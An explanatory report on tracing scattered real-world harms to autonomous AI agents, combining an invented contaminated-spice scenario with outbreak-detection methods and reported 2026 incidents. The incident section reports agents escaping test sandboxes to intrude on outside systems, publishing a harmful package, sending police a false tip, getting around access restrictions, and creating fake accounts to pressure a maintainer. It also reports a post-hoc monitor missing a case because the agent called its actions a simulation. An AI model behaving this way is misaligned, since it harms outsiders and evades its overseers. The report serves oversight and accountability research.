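# Attributing diffuse physical-world harms to autonomous AI agents

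## What does it mean to attribute a scattered harm to an AI agent?

Attributing a harm to an AI agent means showing that a particular agent's decisions helped cause it and finding out who ran that agent. This work draws on outbreak investigation, in which health officials trace scattered illnesses to a food or another product, and digital forensics, in which examiners reconstruct events from computer records. The two fields have had little to do with each other. Cases are hard for both fields when the victims live far apart, are harmed weeks apart and have no reason to suspect that software was involved.

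### Agents, operators and developers

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes the loop at the core of an agent. A language model plans a step. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the plan into an action, such as sending an email or placing an order. It then feeds the outcome back to the model, which plans again.

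The cutoff for "little" human direction is a matter of convention. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that the field has no standard measure of autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed products, uses a working threshold that requires a system to reliably manage at least three tool calls on its own and accept a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most agents fall well short of full autonomy. An investigator should therefore expect to find a person who set the goal and perhaps others who approved some of the steps.

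The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and sets its goal, and the developer is the company that makes the underlying model. They hold different evidence. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the operator controls the agent's instructions and tools, while the company hosting the model (often the developer, sometimes a separate firm) sees only the calls to the model and the account behind them. The victims usually have neither kind of record. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) stresses that the people an agent affects may never have operated it or delegated anything to it.

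### How agents reach the physical world

Most agents still work on software. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that 67% served software development and other IT work. But between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65%. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Most of the tools that change something do things like edit files. A few reach further, by four main routes.

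Reid and colleagues report that, in purchasing, agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits. *Agentic AI in food boosts decision-making* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) describes how food manufacturers can use agents to balance demand, production capacity, ingredients and inventory, with people setting the objectives. In logistics, agents from HappyRobot negotiate rates with hauliers and book freight for operators including DHL and Ryder.

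Agents also hire people. Semafor counted more than 11,000 job ads in February 2026 on RentAHuman, a site where agents pay people for physical errands (*AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*). By July more than 776,000 people had signed up, according to the platform's own figures, cited in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that an agent running a café for the startup Andon Labs posted job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

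The last route is operating equipment directly. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed its Model Hardware Standard, a common layer through which agents can find and operate programmable devices. Zhu and Cai judge that experiments with robots and automated laboratories have shown this is feasible within bounds, but have not yet shown that agents can work reliably unattended in the open world.

On the first three routes, a person or an ordinary company performs the physical act, so the physical trail looks the same as it would without an agent. For example, a driver who delivers a pallet leaves the same delivery note whether a clerk or an agent booked the truck.

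### A contaminated spice

In an invented case, a food maker tells its AI purchasing agent to cut costs, and the agent switches to a cheaper supplier of a ground spice. A second firm's agent checks the new supplier's documents for the food maker and accepts them. A third firm's agent schedules the delivery. The spice carries harmful bacteria. The food maker mixes it into several products, and over three months 60 people in 14 states fall ill. Neither the agents nor the people who ran them intended harm.

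Sixty cases in 14 states average about four per state and fewer than five a week nationwide. A doctor treating one of these patients sees only a stomach illness. Few of the patients could name the spice, since they ate it as an ingredient in other food. This is a diffuse harm, meaning damage spread over many victims, places or times, so that no single case reveals the common cause.

Scattered harms contrast with accidents such as a robot arm striking a factory worker. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a method for dividing responsibility for such accidents. The operator first declares a condition, for example that the distance between robot and worker fell below the safe minimum, which becomes true at one recorded moment. The software then works backwards from that moment through the signed messages that the machines and their controllers exchanged, on the assumption that all influence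 between them passed through the recorded channel. Du and Chen intend the method to resolve disputes that people cannot settle with today's logs, in which the machine's vendor, the algorithm's provider and the factory's operator all have reason to blame one another.

The spice case has none of these aids to attribution. Sixty people fell ill, each at a different time, and at first nobody knew the illnesses were connected. The three firms shared no message channel. The bacteria travelled in a sack, and no log recorded their movement.

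Diffuse harms differ from harms that never occur as discrete events, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, observes that some harms are missing from incident databases for this reason. The spice illnesses are discrete, each with its own date and patient, and only the connection between them is hidden. They would probably be missing from the databases too. Hoffmann's framework counts something as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage, and the database Hoffmann analysed depends on reports by journalists, who can't report a link between an agent and an outbreak if nobody has noticed it.

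The other related concept is what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, where many individually reasonable actions together produce a harm and no single step is decisive. That term describes the causes, whereas diffuse harm describes the damage. One bad order by one agent could sicken people in 14 states, and a dozen agents could together cause a single warehouse fire. The spice case is difficult because both its causes and its damage may well be diffuse.

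### Five tasks under one name

People use "attribution" for several tasks. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) separate three: reconstructing what occurred, establishing what caused it, and deciding who is answerable. They argue that each has its own standard of evidence. Reid and colleagues distinguish finding the agent that caused an outcome from finding the person or organisation that authorised it, which is a fourth task. Diffuse harms add a fifth, noticing the harm, which has to come first.

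| Task | The question in the spice case | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a common cause | Do these 60 illnesses belong together? | Case reports from many places, laboratory comparisons of the bacteria, the number of cases to expect in an ordinary month |
| Reconstructing what happened | How did the spice reach the patients, and what did each agent do on the way? | Invoices, delivery records, lot codes (identifiers for single batches), the agents' logs |
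| Showing causation | Would these people have fallen ill if the agent had kept the old supplier? | Comparisons with what would otherwise have happened, such as tests of the old supplier's spice or re-runs of the agent's decision |
| Identifying the agent and its operator | Which running copy placed the order, and for whom? | Login credentials, account records, the model host's logs |
| Deciding who is answerable | Who owed these customers care and failed to give it? | Contracts, permissions, the instructions that people gave the agents, and the law |

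Completing one task does not complete the next. The food maker might admit on the first day that its agent placed the order. That would identify the agent but would not show that its choice caused the illnesses, because the old supplier's spice might have carried the same bacteria. Health officials might also prove that the spice made people ill without ever learning that an agent had chosen it. Chocron and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a 2026 hacking case, that a victim can detect and even stop an agent's harmful actions without finding out whose agent it is.

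Reconstruction requires the widest range of records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. An investigator with only the logs might see that the agent searched a supplier directory but not know what the directory contained that day.

A party can also be at fault without having caused the harm. Du and Chen report their findings under four headings from negligence law (duty, breach, causation and harm) so that a verdict can record a breach that made no difference to the outcome. Suppose the second firm's agent skipped a required check of the supplier's papers, but the papers would have passed. The firm breached its duty, but the breach did not make anyone sick. More data would help establish whether a breach caused harm, but it would not help much with the fifth task, which depends on what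 the parties owed one another.

### Where the trail could break

An investigator works backwards from the patients, and this can fail at the first step because some patients never see a doctor and others see doctors who order no laboratory test. If officials do connect the cases, they still have to narrow a list of meals to a handful of products, trace those products to one shared ingredient, and then identify the batch. They can't identify the batch if a factory blended sacks from two suppliers without recording the lot codes.

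Suppose investigators trace the outbreak as far as the food maker's purchase order. In an ordinary outbreak, they would go to the supplier next, and the reason for the order would hardly matter. To attribute the harm to an AI agent, they need to know whether an agent placed the order and why. The order shows a price, a date and a company name, but it may not show either of those things. That information is in the agent's transcript, the stored record of its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results, if the food maker kept one.

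Tracing the harm further requires records from outside the company. Reid and colleagues describe a "broken attribution chain", in which each organisation logs its own agents and nobody can link the logs between organisations. The food maker's records might show only that the supplier's papers came back as accepted. The other firm's records show what its agent checked, but a firm facing 60 injury claims has little reason to volunteer them.

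Identification can also fail inside a single company. The agent may act through a login that several people share. It may serve several departments without a record of who requested which task. Or the company's identity system may never have tied the agent to a responsible person. Reid and colleagues think existing standards can close all of these gaps.

Now suppose every record survives. Switching to a cheaper supplier was a sensible response to an instruction to cut costs. If the papers looked in order, accepting them was sensible, and so was scheduling the truck. Reid and colleagues conclude that where no step was decisive, investigators can attribute the outcome only to the participating agents together, and better record-keeping won't change that. The supplier that sold contaminated spice is an obvious culprit, but its guilt doesn't settle what the agents contributed.

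### What agents make harder, and what they may make easier

Much of this problem is old, though agents make it worse. Long supply chains spread responsibility thinly with or without AI, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the "nobody's fault" environment that results when many organisations build and use a system and few keep good records. Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers are just as hard to trace as agents.

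The most familiar complaint is about speed. Chocron and colleagues argue that existing methods suffice for single incidents, but that agents will generate incidents faster than investigators can work through them. That worry fits spam and hacking better than a slow outbreak. In the spice case, speed matters because it leaves fewer people who can explain what happened. Reid and colleagues warn that people who review a fast stream of agent decisions begin to approve them by reflex, so a manager's sign-off on the spice order may reveal almost nothing about why the order changed.

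Harm is also harder to attribute when many agents run on the same model, because, as Stein notes, a flaw in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the second firm's agent accepted bad papers because of a weakness in its model, agents at other firms may have done the same that month. Officials would then face several small outbreaks involving different foods and suppliers, and asking patients what they ate would not reveal that the common cause was a model.

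Delegation across firms hides the participants from one another. Srinivasan (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2026) points out that a coordinating agent can pick other companies' agents while it runs, so no human chose the combination and the company that deployed the coordinator may not know which agents did the work. The food maker, for example, might sincerely believe that a clerk had read the supplier's papers.

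Many agents run only briefly. The copy that moved the spice order may have run for a few minutes, so investigators cannot question it three months later. A new copy of the same model can produce an explanation, but it has no memory of the event. Long-running agents also lose information about their earlier actions. The agent in charge of a Stockholm café ordered 6,000 napkins. In AP's *The barista is human* (2026), an employee of Andon Labs, which runs the experiment, attributed the agent's ordering problems to old orders dropping out of the text that the model works from. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds that investigators may have to combine the logs of several agents when one continues another's work.

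An agent can leave a full transcript of a purchase, including the exact instruction to cut costs, the supplier listings it retrieved and the reasoning it wrote before it placed the order, whereas a human buyer leaves a few emails and a fading memory. The model's host may also have a copy of part of this record, since Chocron and colleagues assume that hosts log the input, output, time, session and account for every call. Investigators can also re-run the episode with the cheap supplier's documents altered to see whether the decision changes, which they can't do with a human buyer.

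A transcript still needs to be checked against outside evidence. Sardianos and colleagues treat an agent's stated reasons as something to be explained rather than as testimony, because research has found that these reasons often don't reflect what drove the behaviour. They also stress that the record comes from the system under suspicion. Transcripts can also contain plain errors. Lichtenberg describes an overloaded purchasing agent that recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. Checking the invoices would quickly expose that mistake.

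Delay may be the biggest obstacle to attribution. Chocron and colleagues assume that hosts keep their logs only for a limited period, and the spice decision came before the first illness. A host that deletes its logs after 30 days would have erased the record of that decision long before the last of the 60 patients fell ill.

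## What have agents already done to outsiders, and how was it found out?

In 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI agents they were testing or using had acted against outsiders. These incidents happened on computers rather than in the physical world, so they only loosely resemble the spice case, but the accounts often include who noticed, from what records and after how long. In every case where it is clear who discovered the incident, the organisation running the agent noticed before the victim did, and often took months to do so.

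### Three intrusions that nobody had noticed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked whether its own Claude models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By July 24, Anthropic had found three incidents, in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. On July 27, it notified Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, and began contacting the victims.

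The earliest incidents, from April, went unnoticed for about three months, although the evidence was in the transcripts. The search that found the incidents took two days. In each test, the model was told to attack a made-up company on a practice network with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

Anthropic had the records but had not read most of them. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. The three incidents came from six runs, or about one run in 23,500, and four of the six hit the same organisation. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any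 of the six.

The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing had not noticed anything either. In the most serious incident, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data.

Another of the three comes closest to a diffuse harm. An agent published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that the agent had not known existed. As in the spice case, one agent's decision affected strangers through an ordinary distribution channel. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package without anyone needing to establish who or what had published it. Anthropic later traced it to the agent using its own transcripts.

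### Searching 481 million transcripts

The July review was incomplete. In September Anthropic explained that it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. It said the agents had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. When they scanned it, they found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. This was the oldest of the four incidents, and it was found at least six months after it happened.

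Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all the records of its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking, training environments, and the logs of subagents (helpers that another agent starts). The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total.
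2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence that the search misses little, because a method that catches only 70% of such incidents would still catch all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, and they were all of one kind, since they occurred in hacking tests built by the same partner.

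A model used as the reader may also miss harm. Anthropic tested a newer set of monitors, which check an agent's written reasoning after the fact, on the three incidents from July. They caught two but would have missed the PyPI case, because the agent repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify its actions as harmless. Monitors that block actions as they happen did better, and Anthropic reports that they catch these behaviours reliably.

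### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Less than three weeks after publishing those results, Anthropic found another case, which the wide search had either not covered or not counted as serious. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had used a public web form to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying anything, but not submitting forms.

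The tip mentioned a sighting of someone "matching the description", though the website contained no description. It asked the police to get in touch, but the model had left the name and contact fields empty. The police system marked the message as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, the department learned of the incident from Anthropic and then found the message in its records.

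The spam filter kept the false tip out of a murder investigation, but it also gave nobody a reason to look into where the message came from, because a vague, unsigned note looks like any other junk. PyPI's defences similarly limited the damage without revealing that an AI agent was behind it.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch and the BBC, says the police were told on October 7. Anthropic's own report gives October 8 and says the company shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. The police, who heard about 12 weeks after the tip was sent, called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Almost nine-tenths of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, so faster reporting alone would not have shortened it much.

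Once someone looked, the case was easy to confirm. Anthropic had a transcript in which the model submitted the form, and the police had a stored message with a date and time. The two organisations had made these records independently, which is the kind of outside check an agent's transcript needs.

The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to, so outsiders can't ask them whether they had noticed anything themselves. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce,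 quoted by Bot Mutiny, found the voluntary disclosure encouraging but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### An alarm from network traffic

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident of its own on July 28, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the same hacking test and found 10 in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action aimed at real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

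AISI (2026) reports that in the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It published an incident report on August 4, a week after the alarm.

AISI, the operator here, noticed the problem without being told by the developers. Its first clue came from network monitoring, which can raise an alarm during a run and doesn't depend on how an agent describes its actions. The transcripts then showed the extent of the problem. Reading them was manageable because there were only 122 runs and the behaviour was common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access,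 so this rate isn't comparable with the one in 23,500 from Anthropic's July review.

### Cases without a clear discoverer

It is less clear who first noticed the intrusion at Hugging Face. Anthropic's July report lists several differences between its own incidents and OpenAI's, including that Anthropic found its incidents through a proactive review, when the affected organisations had detected nothing. This suggests that Hugging Face may have detected something, but the evidence is indirect and comes from a competitor of OpenAI, so it isn't conclusive.

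During a security test in May, Google's Gemini got into websites belonging to three real companies. Google says the model stopped each time. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google did not disclose the intrusions until the Wall Street Journal approached it. The story was public by September 19, roughly four months after the test. The newspaper's enquiry does not show who first discovered the intrusions, and Google may have known about them for most of that time.

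Bot Mutiny also cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI agents broke into websites, including some run by the Australian government. It doesn't give the dates or identify who discovered the break-ins, so this case doesn't yet add to the evidence about how such incidents are detected.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it first | Time until discovery | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
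| Three intrusions by Claude models | Earliest in April | Anthropic, July 24 | About three to four months for the earliest | Victims from July 27 |
| Fourth intrusion, by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, August | Six to eight months | Victims by September 9 |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July 18 | Anthropic, September 28 | 72 days | Police on October 7 or 8 |
| AISI's hacking test | July 28 or earlier | AISI, July 28 | Unclear | Public on August 4 |
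| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | By July 21 | Unclear, perhaps Hugging Face | Unclear | Public on July 21 |
| Gemini and three companies' websites | May | Unclear | Unclear | Public by September 19, after a newspaper's enquiry |
| OpenAI agents on Australian government sites | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Public by October |

The table probably makes operators and developers look better at discovery than they are. It would leave out an intrusion that a company noticed but blamed on an ordinary hacker, or an incident that a developer found but kept to itself. The delays are also biased, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet.

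### Injuries and contaminated products

None of these accounts describes a bodily injury or a contaminated product, but this is weak evidence that no agent has caused one. The agents in these incidents were mostly taking hacking tests or browsing websites, and the people who searched the transcripts were looking for agents that had reached computers they should not have. Anthropic's largest search began with signs of internet access and was not designed to find a purchase that later made somebody ill, so it might well have failed to flag one.

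### Why these cases were close to a best case

Anthropic had advantages that an investigator of the spice outbreak would lack. It had developed the models and was running them, so it could search complete transcripts without another company's permission, while the food maker's investigators would need records from at least three firms. Anthropic also still had the transcript of the January incident in August.

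The tests also made misbehaviour easy to define. An agent on a sealed practice network should never contact a real company, so a simple scan for internet access could discard 98% of the transcripts before a model read any of them. The same scan would flag nearly everything a purchasing agent did, because its job is to contact real companies.

Each of the four intrusions involved a single agent working alone, so nobody had to work out which agent had acted or divide responsibility among several. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. Identifying whom to notify was also fairly simple, because the agents had dealt directly with the systems they harmed and the transcripts recorded this. Anthropic still took months to find the incidents, and its first search missed one.

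More thorough searching would shorten those delays, but not the delay in the spice case, because the purchasing agent's transcript would contain no forbidden action and none of the 60 patients' names. Anthropic and AISI could start from the agent and find the people it had affected. In the spice case, nobody would have a reason to open the transcript until health officials had connected the illnesses and traced them to the food maker.

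## How would anyone notice that scattered cases share a cause?

Health officials usually discover an outbreak by counting cases and comparing the bacteria from different patients. Both methods rely on information that doctors and laboratories collect about every confirmed case, before anyone suspects a common cause. Hardly any such information exists for harm caused by AI agents.

### How an illness becomes a case

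Most foodborne illnesses are never counted. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) generally learns of a patient only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor sends a sample to a laboratory, the laboratory finds the germ, and a health department passes the result on. *Food Safety* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, cites a CDC estimate that foodborne Salmonella causes 29 illnesses for every case that laboratories detect.

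If the contaminated spice carried Salmonella and sickened only 60 people, laboratories would confirm only about two of the cases, and nobody would notice an outbreak. For laboratories to confirm 60 cases, roughly 1,700 people would have to fall ill. The 60 patients in the spice case must therefore be confirmed cases from a much larger outbreak.

Even confirmed cases mostly look unconnected. According to CDC, about 95% of foodborne illnesses are sporadic, meaning they don't belong to an outbreak. But CDC counts an outbreak only when an investigation has linked at least two illnesses to the same food, so some of that 95% may belong to outbreaks nobody recognised.

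### Counting cases against a baseline

Surveillance starts with a case definition, a rule for which illnesses to count together. *Investigations of Possible Multistate Outbreaks of Salmonella, Shiga Toxin–Producing Escherichia coli*, by Marshall, Nguyen and colleagues, describes the rule CDC used in 2016. CDC defined a possible multistate outbreak as a group of people in two or more states with the same strain of bacteria. Its laboratory network searched illnesses reported in the previous 60 days, or 120 days for Listeria, which can take over a month to make someone ill.

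Officials also need a baseline, the number of cases to expect when nothing unusual is happening. Suppose a state averages 20 cases of some illness a month. If the cases occur independently, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k cases is 20^k e^(−20) / k!. The standard deviation is the square root of 20, or about 4.5, so months with 16 or 24 cases are routine. The probability of 30 or more cases in a given month is 2.2%.

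If a state averages 20 cases of an illness a month, 30 cases would look suspicious to someone who watched only that illness in that state. But a system that watched 1,000 combinations of illness and place, each with the same average, and raised an alarm at 30 cases would raise about 22 false alarms a month on average. Raising the threshold to 36 cases cuts the false alarms to less than one a month, but the system then misses more real outbreaks. If contaminated food adds ten cases to one combination, the count reaches 30 about 53% of the time but 36 only 11% of the time.

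Harm is very hard to detect when it is spread across many categories. Ten extra cases spread evenly over ten categories raise the average in each from 20 to 21, and the chance that a given category reaches 30 rises only from 2.2% to 3.4%. Pooling the categories doesn't help much, because the total rises only from 200 to 210, and a total of that size normally varies by about 14.

If an excess of cases lasts, counting over a longer period makes it easier to distinguish from chance. CDC's 2016 assessments used a cumulative sum algorithm, which keeps a running total of how far the counts exceed what is expected. With a baseline of 20 cases a month, chance alone produces 25 or more cases in about one month in six, but it produces 100 or more over four months only 1.7% of the time. The drawback is that people keep falling ill during those four months.

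### Matching the bacteria

Genetic fingerprinting lets officials split one large category of cases into many small ones. Salmonella cases as a whole are common, but a single strain may be very rare. Suppose a strain normally causes one case in every ten two-month periods. Three or more cases in one period would happen by chance about 0.015% of the time. If officials set the alert threshold at three cases and checked 1,000 such strains every two months, they would get about one false alarm a year.

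In the United States, a network of local, state and federal laboratories called PulseNet compares bacteria from patients across the country to find cases that may share a cause. Marshall and colleagues report that PulseNet detected 200 of the 230 possible multistate outbreaks that CDC assessed in 2016, though many of those turned out not to be outbreaks. State and local health departments detected 25, and federal food regulators detected five.

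At that time PulseNet still relied largely on an older fingerprinting method, in which laboratories cut bacterial DNA at particular points and compared the sizes of the pieces. The sizes could be similar for different strains and could vary within the same strain. In *A Critical FDA Program Has Helped Solve Thousands of Foodborne Outbreaks*, Nathan describes a Salmonella outbreak that investigators using this method blamed on tomatoes, when the source was jalapeño peppers.

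Whole-genome sequencing reads nearly all of the DNA. Laboratories can compare a standard set of genes (1,748 for Listeria) and count how many differ between two samples. Someone still has to decide how many differences to allow between samples treated as related. The Minnesota Integrated Food Safety Center of Excellence's *Key Points Cluster Prioritization* (2023) suggests that, for local outbreaks of Salmonella and one dangerous group of E. coli, this can mean starting with as few as two or three patients from different households, with samples collected within 60 days of each other and no more than five differences between them.

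### What sequencing changed for Listeria

Listeria was the first big test, because it is rare and often deadly. In September 2013 US agencies began sequencing every Listeria sample from patients, food and the environment. According to *Implementation of Nationwide Real-time Whole-genome Sequencing to Enhance Listeriosis Outbreak Detection* (2016), the agencies solved two outbreaks in the year before sequencing began, five in the first year of sequencing and nine in the second.

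These numbers are small, and investigators also used patient interviews and supply records, so the results aren't due to sequencing alone. But results from other countries also suggest that sequencing helps. *Real-Time Whole-Genome Sequencing for Surveillance of Listeria monocytogenes, France* reports that sequencing exposed several false clusters produced by the older method and found real ones it had missed. Sequencing took nine working days, compared with seven for the older method.

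Sequencing also lets officials notice smaller outbreaks. Martin Wiedmann, a food scientist at Cornell University, told Nathan that detecting an outbreak could once take 50 cases and that four or five are now enough. His estimate is for foodborne outbreaks in general.

A study that Wiedmann co-wrote, *Retrospective Analysis of Historical Listeria monocytogenes Clinical Isolates, New York, USA, 2000–2021* (Samut, Mendez-Vallellanes and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the older system had overlooked. The researchers sequenced stored bacteria from 1,046 patients and found that 321 of the samples fell into 85 clusters. Of these clusters, 67 contained only two or three patients, and the median time between the first and last case was 2.4 years. Fifteen clusters spanned more than ten years.

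Health officials had missed most of these links. Only one of the 65 clusters with at least one sample from before 2014 had an official cluster code on every sample, compared with 13 of the 20 clusters entirely from 2014 or later. Some of the 85 clusters may not be outbreaks, because a strain can live in several places at once and a genetic match doesn't prove that two patients ate the same food. But a search limited to 120 days would have little chance of finding two linked cases that occurred two years apart.

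Food Safety Magazine describes a slow outbreak that caused 20 known cases in the United States and two in Canada between 2014 and 2022. Investigators looked into it three times before they solved it.

Pooling data across borders also saves time. *Retrospective validation of whole genome sequencing-enhanced surveillance of listeriosis in Europe* examined 2,726 cases from 27 countries. About a third of the samples that matched others belonged to clusters in more than one country, and pooling the data would have revealed these clusters several months earlier on average. In a test on confirmed outbreaks, the method found over 95% of the true links, but only 58–68% of the links it found were correct. Investigators still have to check a match by other means, such as CDC's standard questionnaire, which asks Listeria patients what they ate.

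A genetic match also gives investigators a reason to keep looking. In 2023, six people in Washington State caught Listeria and three died. Laurie Stewart, an epidemiologist there, told Nathan that her team wouldn't have pushed so hard to find a common source without the match. They eventually traced the infections to milkshakes from one fast-food restaurant.

### Searching over space and time

Officials who lack a fingerprint can look for cases that cluster in place and time. Scan statistics automate this search. The software draws a circle on a map and picks a period, such as two weeks, then compares the number of cases inside with the expected number. It repeats this for thousands of circles and periods of different sizes.

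In a widely used version developed by the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff, each combination of circle and period gets a score. If it contains c cases against an expected e, out of C cases in the whole country, the score is

c ln(c/e) + (C − c) ln((C − c)/(C − e)).

With 1,000 cases nationwide, finding 25 cases where 10 were expected gives a score of 8.0. Finding five where two were expected gives only 1.6, although the ratio is the same, because small counts fluctuate more in proportion to their size.

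Testing thousands of circles would normally produce many false alarms. To prevent this, the software runs 999 simulations, each time redistributing all the cases at random in line with the baseline and recording the highest score anywhere on the map. If the highest real score is in the top ten when ranked along with the 999 random ones, chance alone would produce a score that high at most 1% of the time.

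This method controls false alarms but can't compensate for cases being spread thinly. At about four cases per state over three months, the spice outbreak would probably not stand out on any map. A scan could look for clusters by supplier instead of by place, but only if the case reports included the supplier.

### What could serve as an agent's fingerprint?

A laboratory can recover the bacteria that made a patient sick, but no test on the patient can show how a food maker chose its spice supplier. To link cases caused by AI agents, investigators would have to search records for a feature that harmful decisions share and harmless ones rarely have.

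| Possible fingerprint | What it could connect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared supplier | Illnesses from different foods made by different firms | Doesn't show whether an agent chose the supplier |
| Model version | Harms at unrelated firms whose agents share a flaw | A popular model also makes a vast number of harmless decisions |
| Instruction, such as an order to cut costs | Agents that different firms pushed in the same direction | Common, worded in many ways and usually private |
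| Transaction pattern, such as a sudden switch to an untested supplier | Similar decisions by agents on different models | Firms often switch suppliers for good reasons |

A combination of these would work better than any one alone because it would match fewer orders. Agents may soon place a large share of all orders, but only a handful might come from an agent that runs on a model released that week and buys from a supplier with no history. Even a few illnesses linked to those orders would stand out.

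Bacterial fingerprints can't replace this information. If agents with a shared flaw let different contaminated ingredients into several firms, laboratories would correctly sort the resulting illnesses into separate clusters. There might be no clusters at all if each firm's mistake sickened only one or two people. Injuries from badly maintained equipment would be even harder to connect because they leave no bacteria to compare.

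Routine injury data don't seem to include any of the four features in a usable form. According to Marshall and colleagues, CDC's outbreak database held the strain, the dates, the states affected and the patients' age and sex. If investigators identified the food, they added the brand and whether it was imported. Marshall and colleagues list nothing about how a company came to buy an ingredient.

The doctors and laboratories who supply most of the data have no access to a company's purchasing system, and the company has commercial reasons to keep it private. Before AI agents, there was also little reason to ask how a company chose its suppliers, because a clerk's choice at one firm had no hidden connection to a clerk's choice at another.

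The records would also have to last. Samut and colleagues could find clusters spanning two decades because New York had kept the bacteria, but few companies are likely to keep an agent's transcripts for that long.

### Treating AI incidents like a disease

Two proposals from 2026, by teams that share several members, apply public-health methods to AI by counting reported incidents instead of illnesses. Both respond to the problem that the number of reports can rise because AI has become more dangerous, more people use it, or journalists have become more interested in it.

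Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, work mainly with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents drawn largely from news reports. It contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025. They propose three corrections:

1. Estimate when the incidents happened and how many recent ones are still unreported. For self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days.
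2. Divide the count by a measure of use, such as miles driven.
3. Adjust for media attention, for example with data on Google searches.

They then place each type of incident in one of six phases. In the first three, it has no evidenced occurrence, is rare, or is expanding rapidly without effective controls. In the later three, it is endemic (steadily and routinely present) without effective controls, endemic with them, or rare because of them. Each phase calls for a different response, from watching for early signs to audits and mandatory reporting.

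The team tested the AI Incident Database against better data on self-driving cars. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and to disclose how far the cars drive. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database listed at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month.

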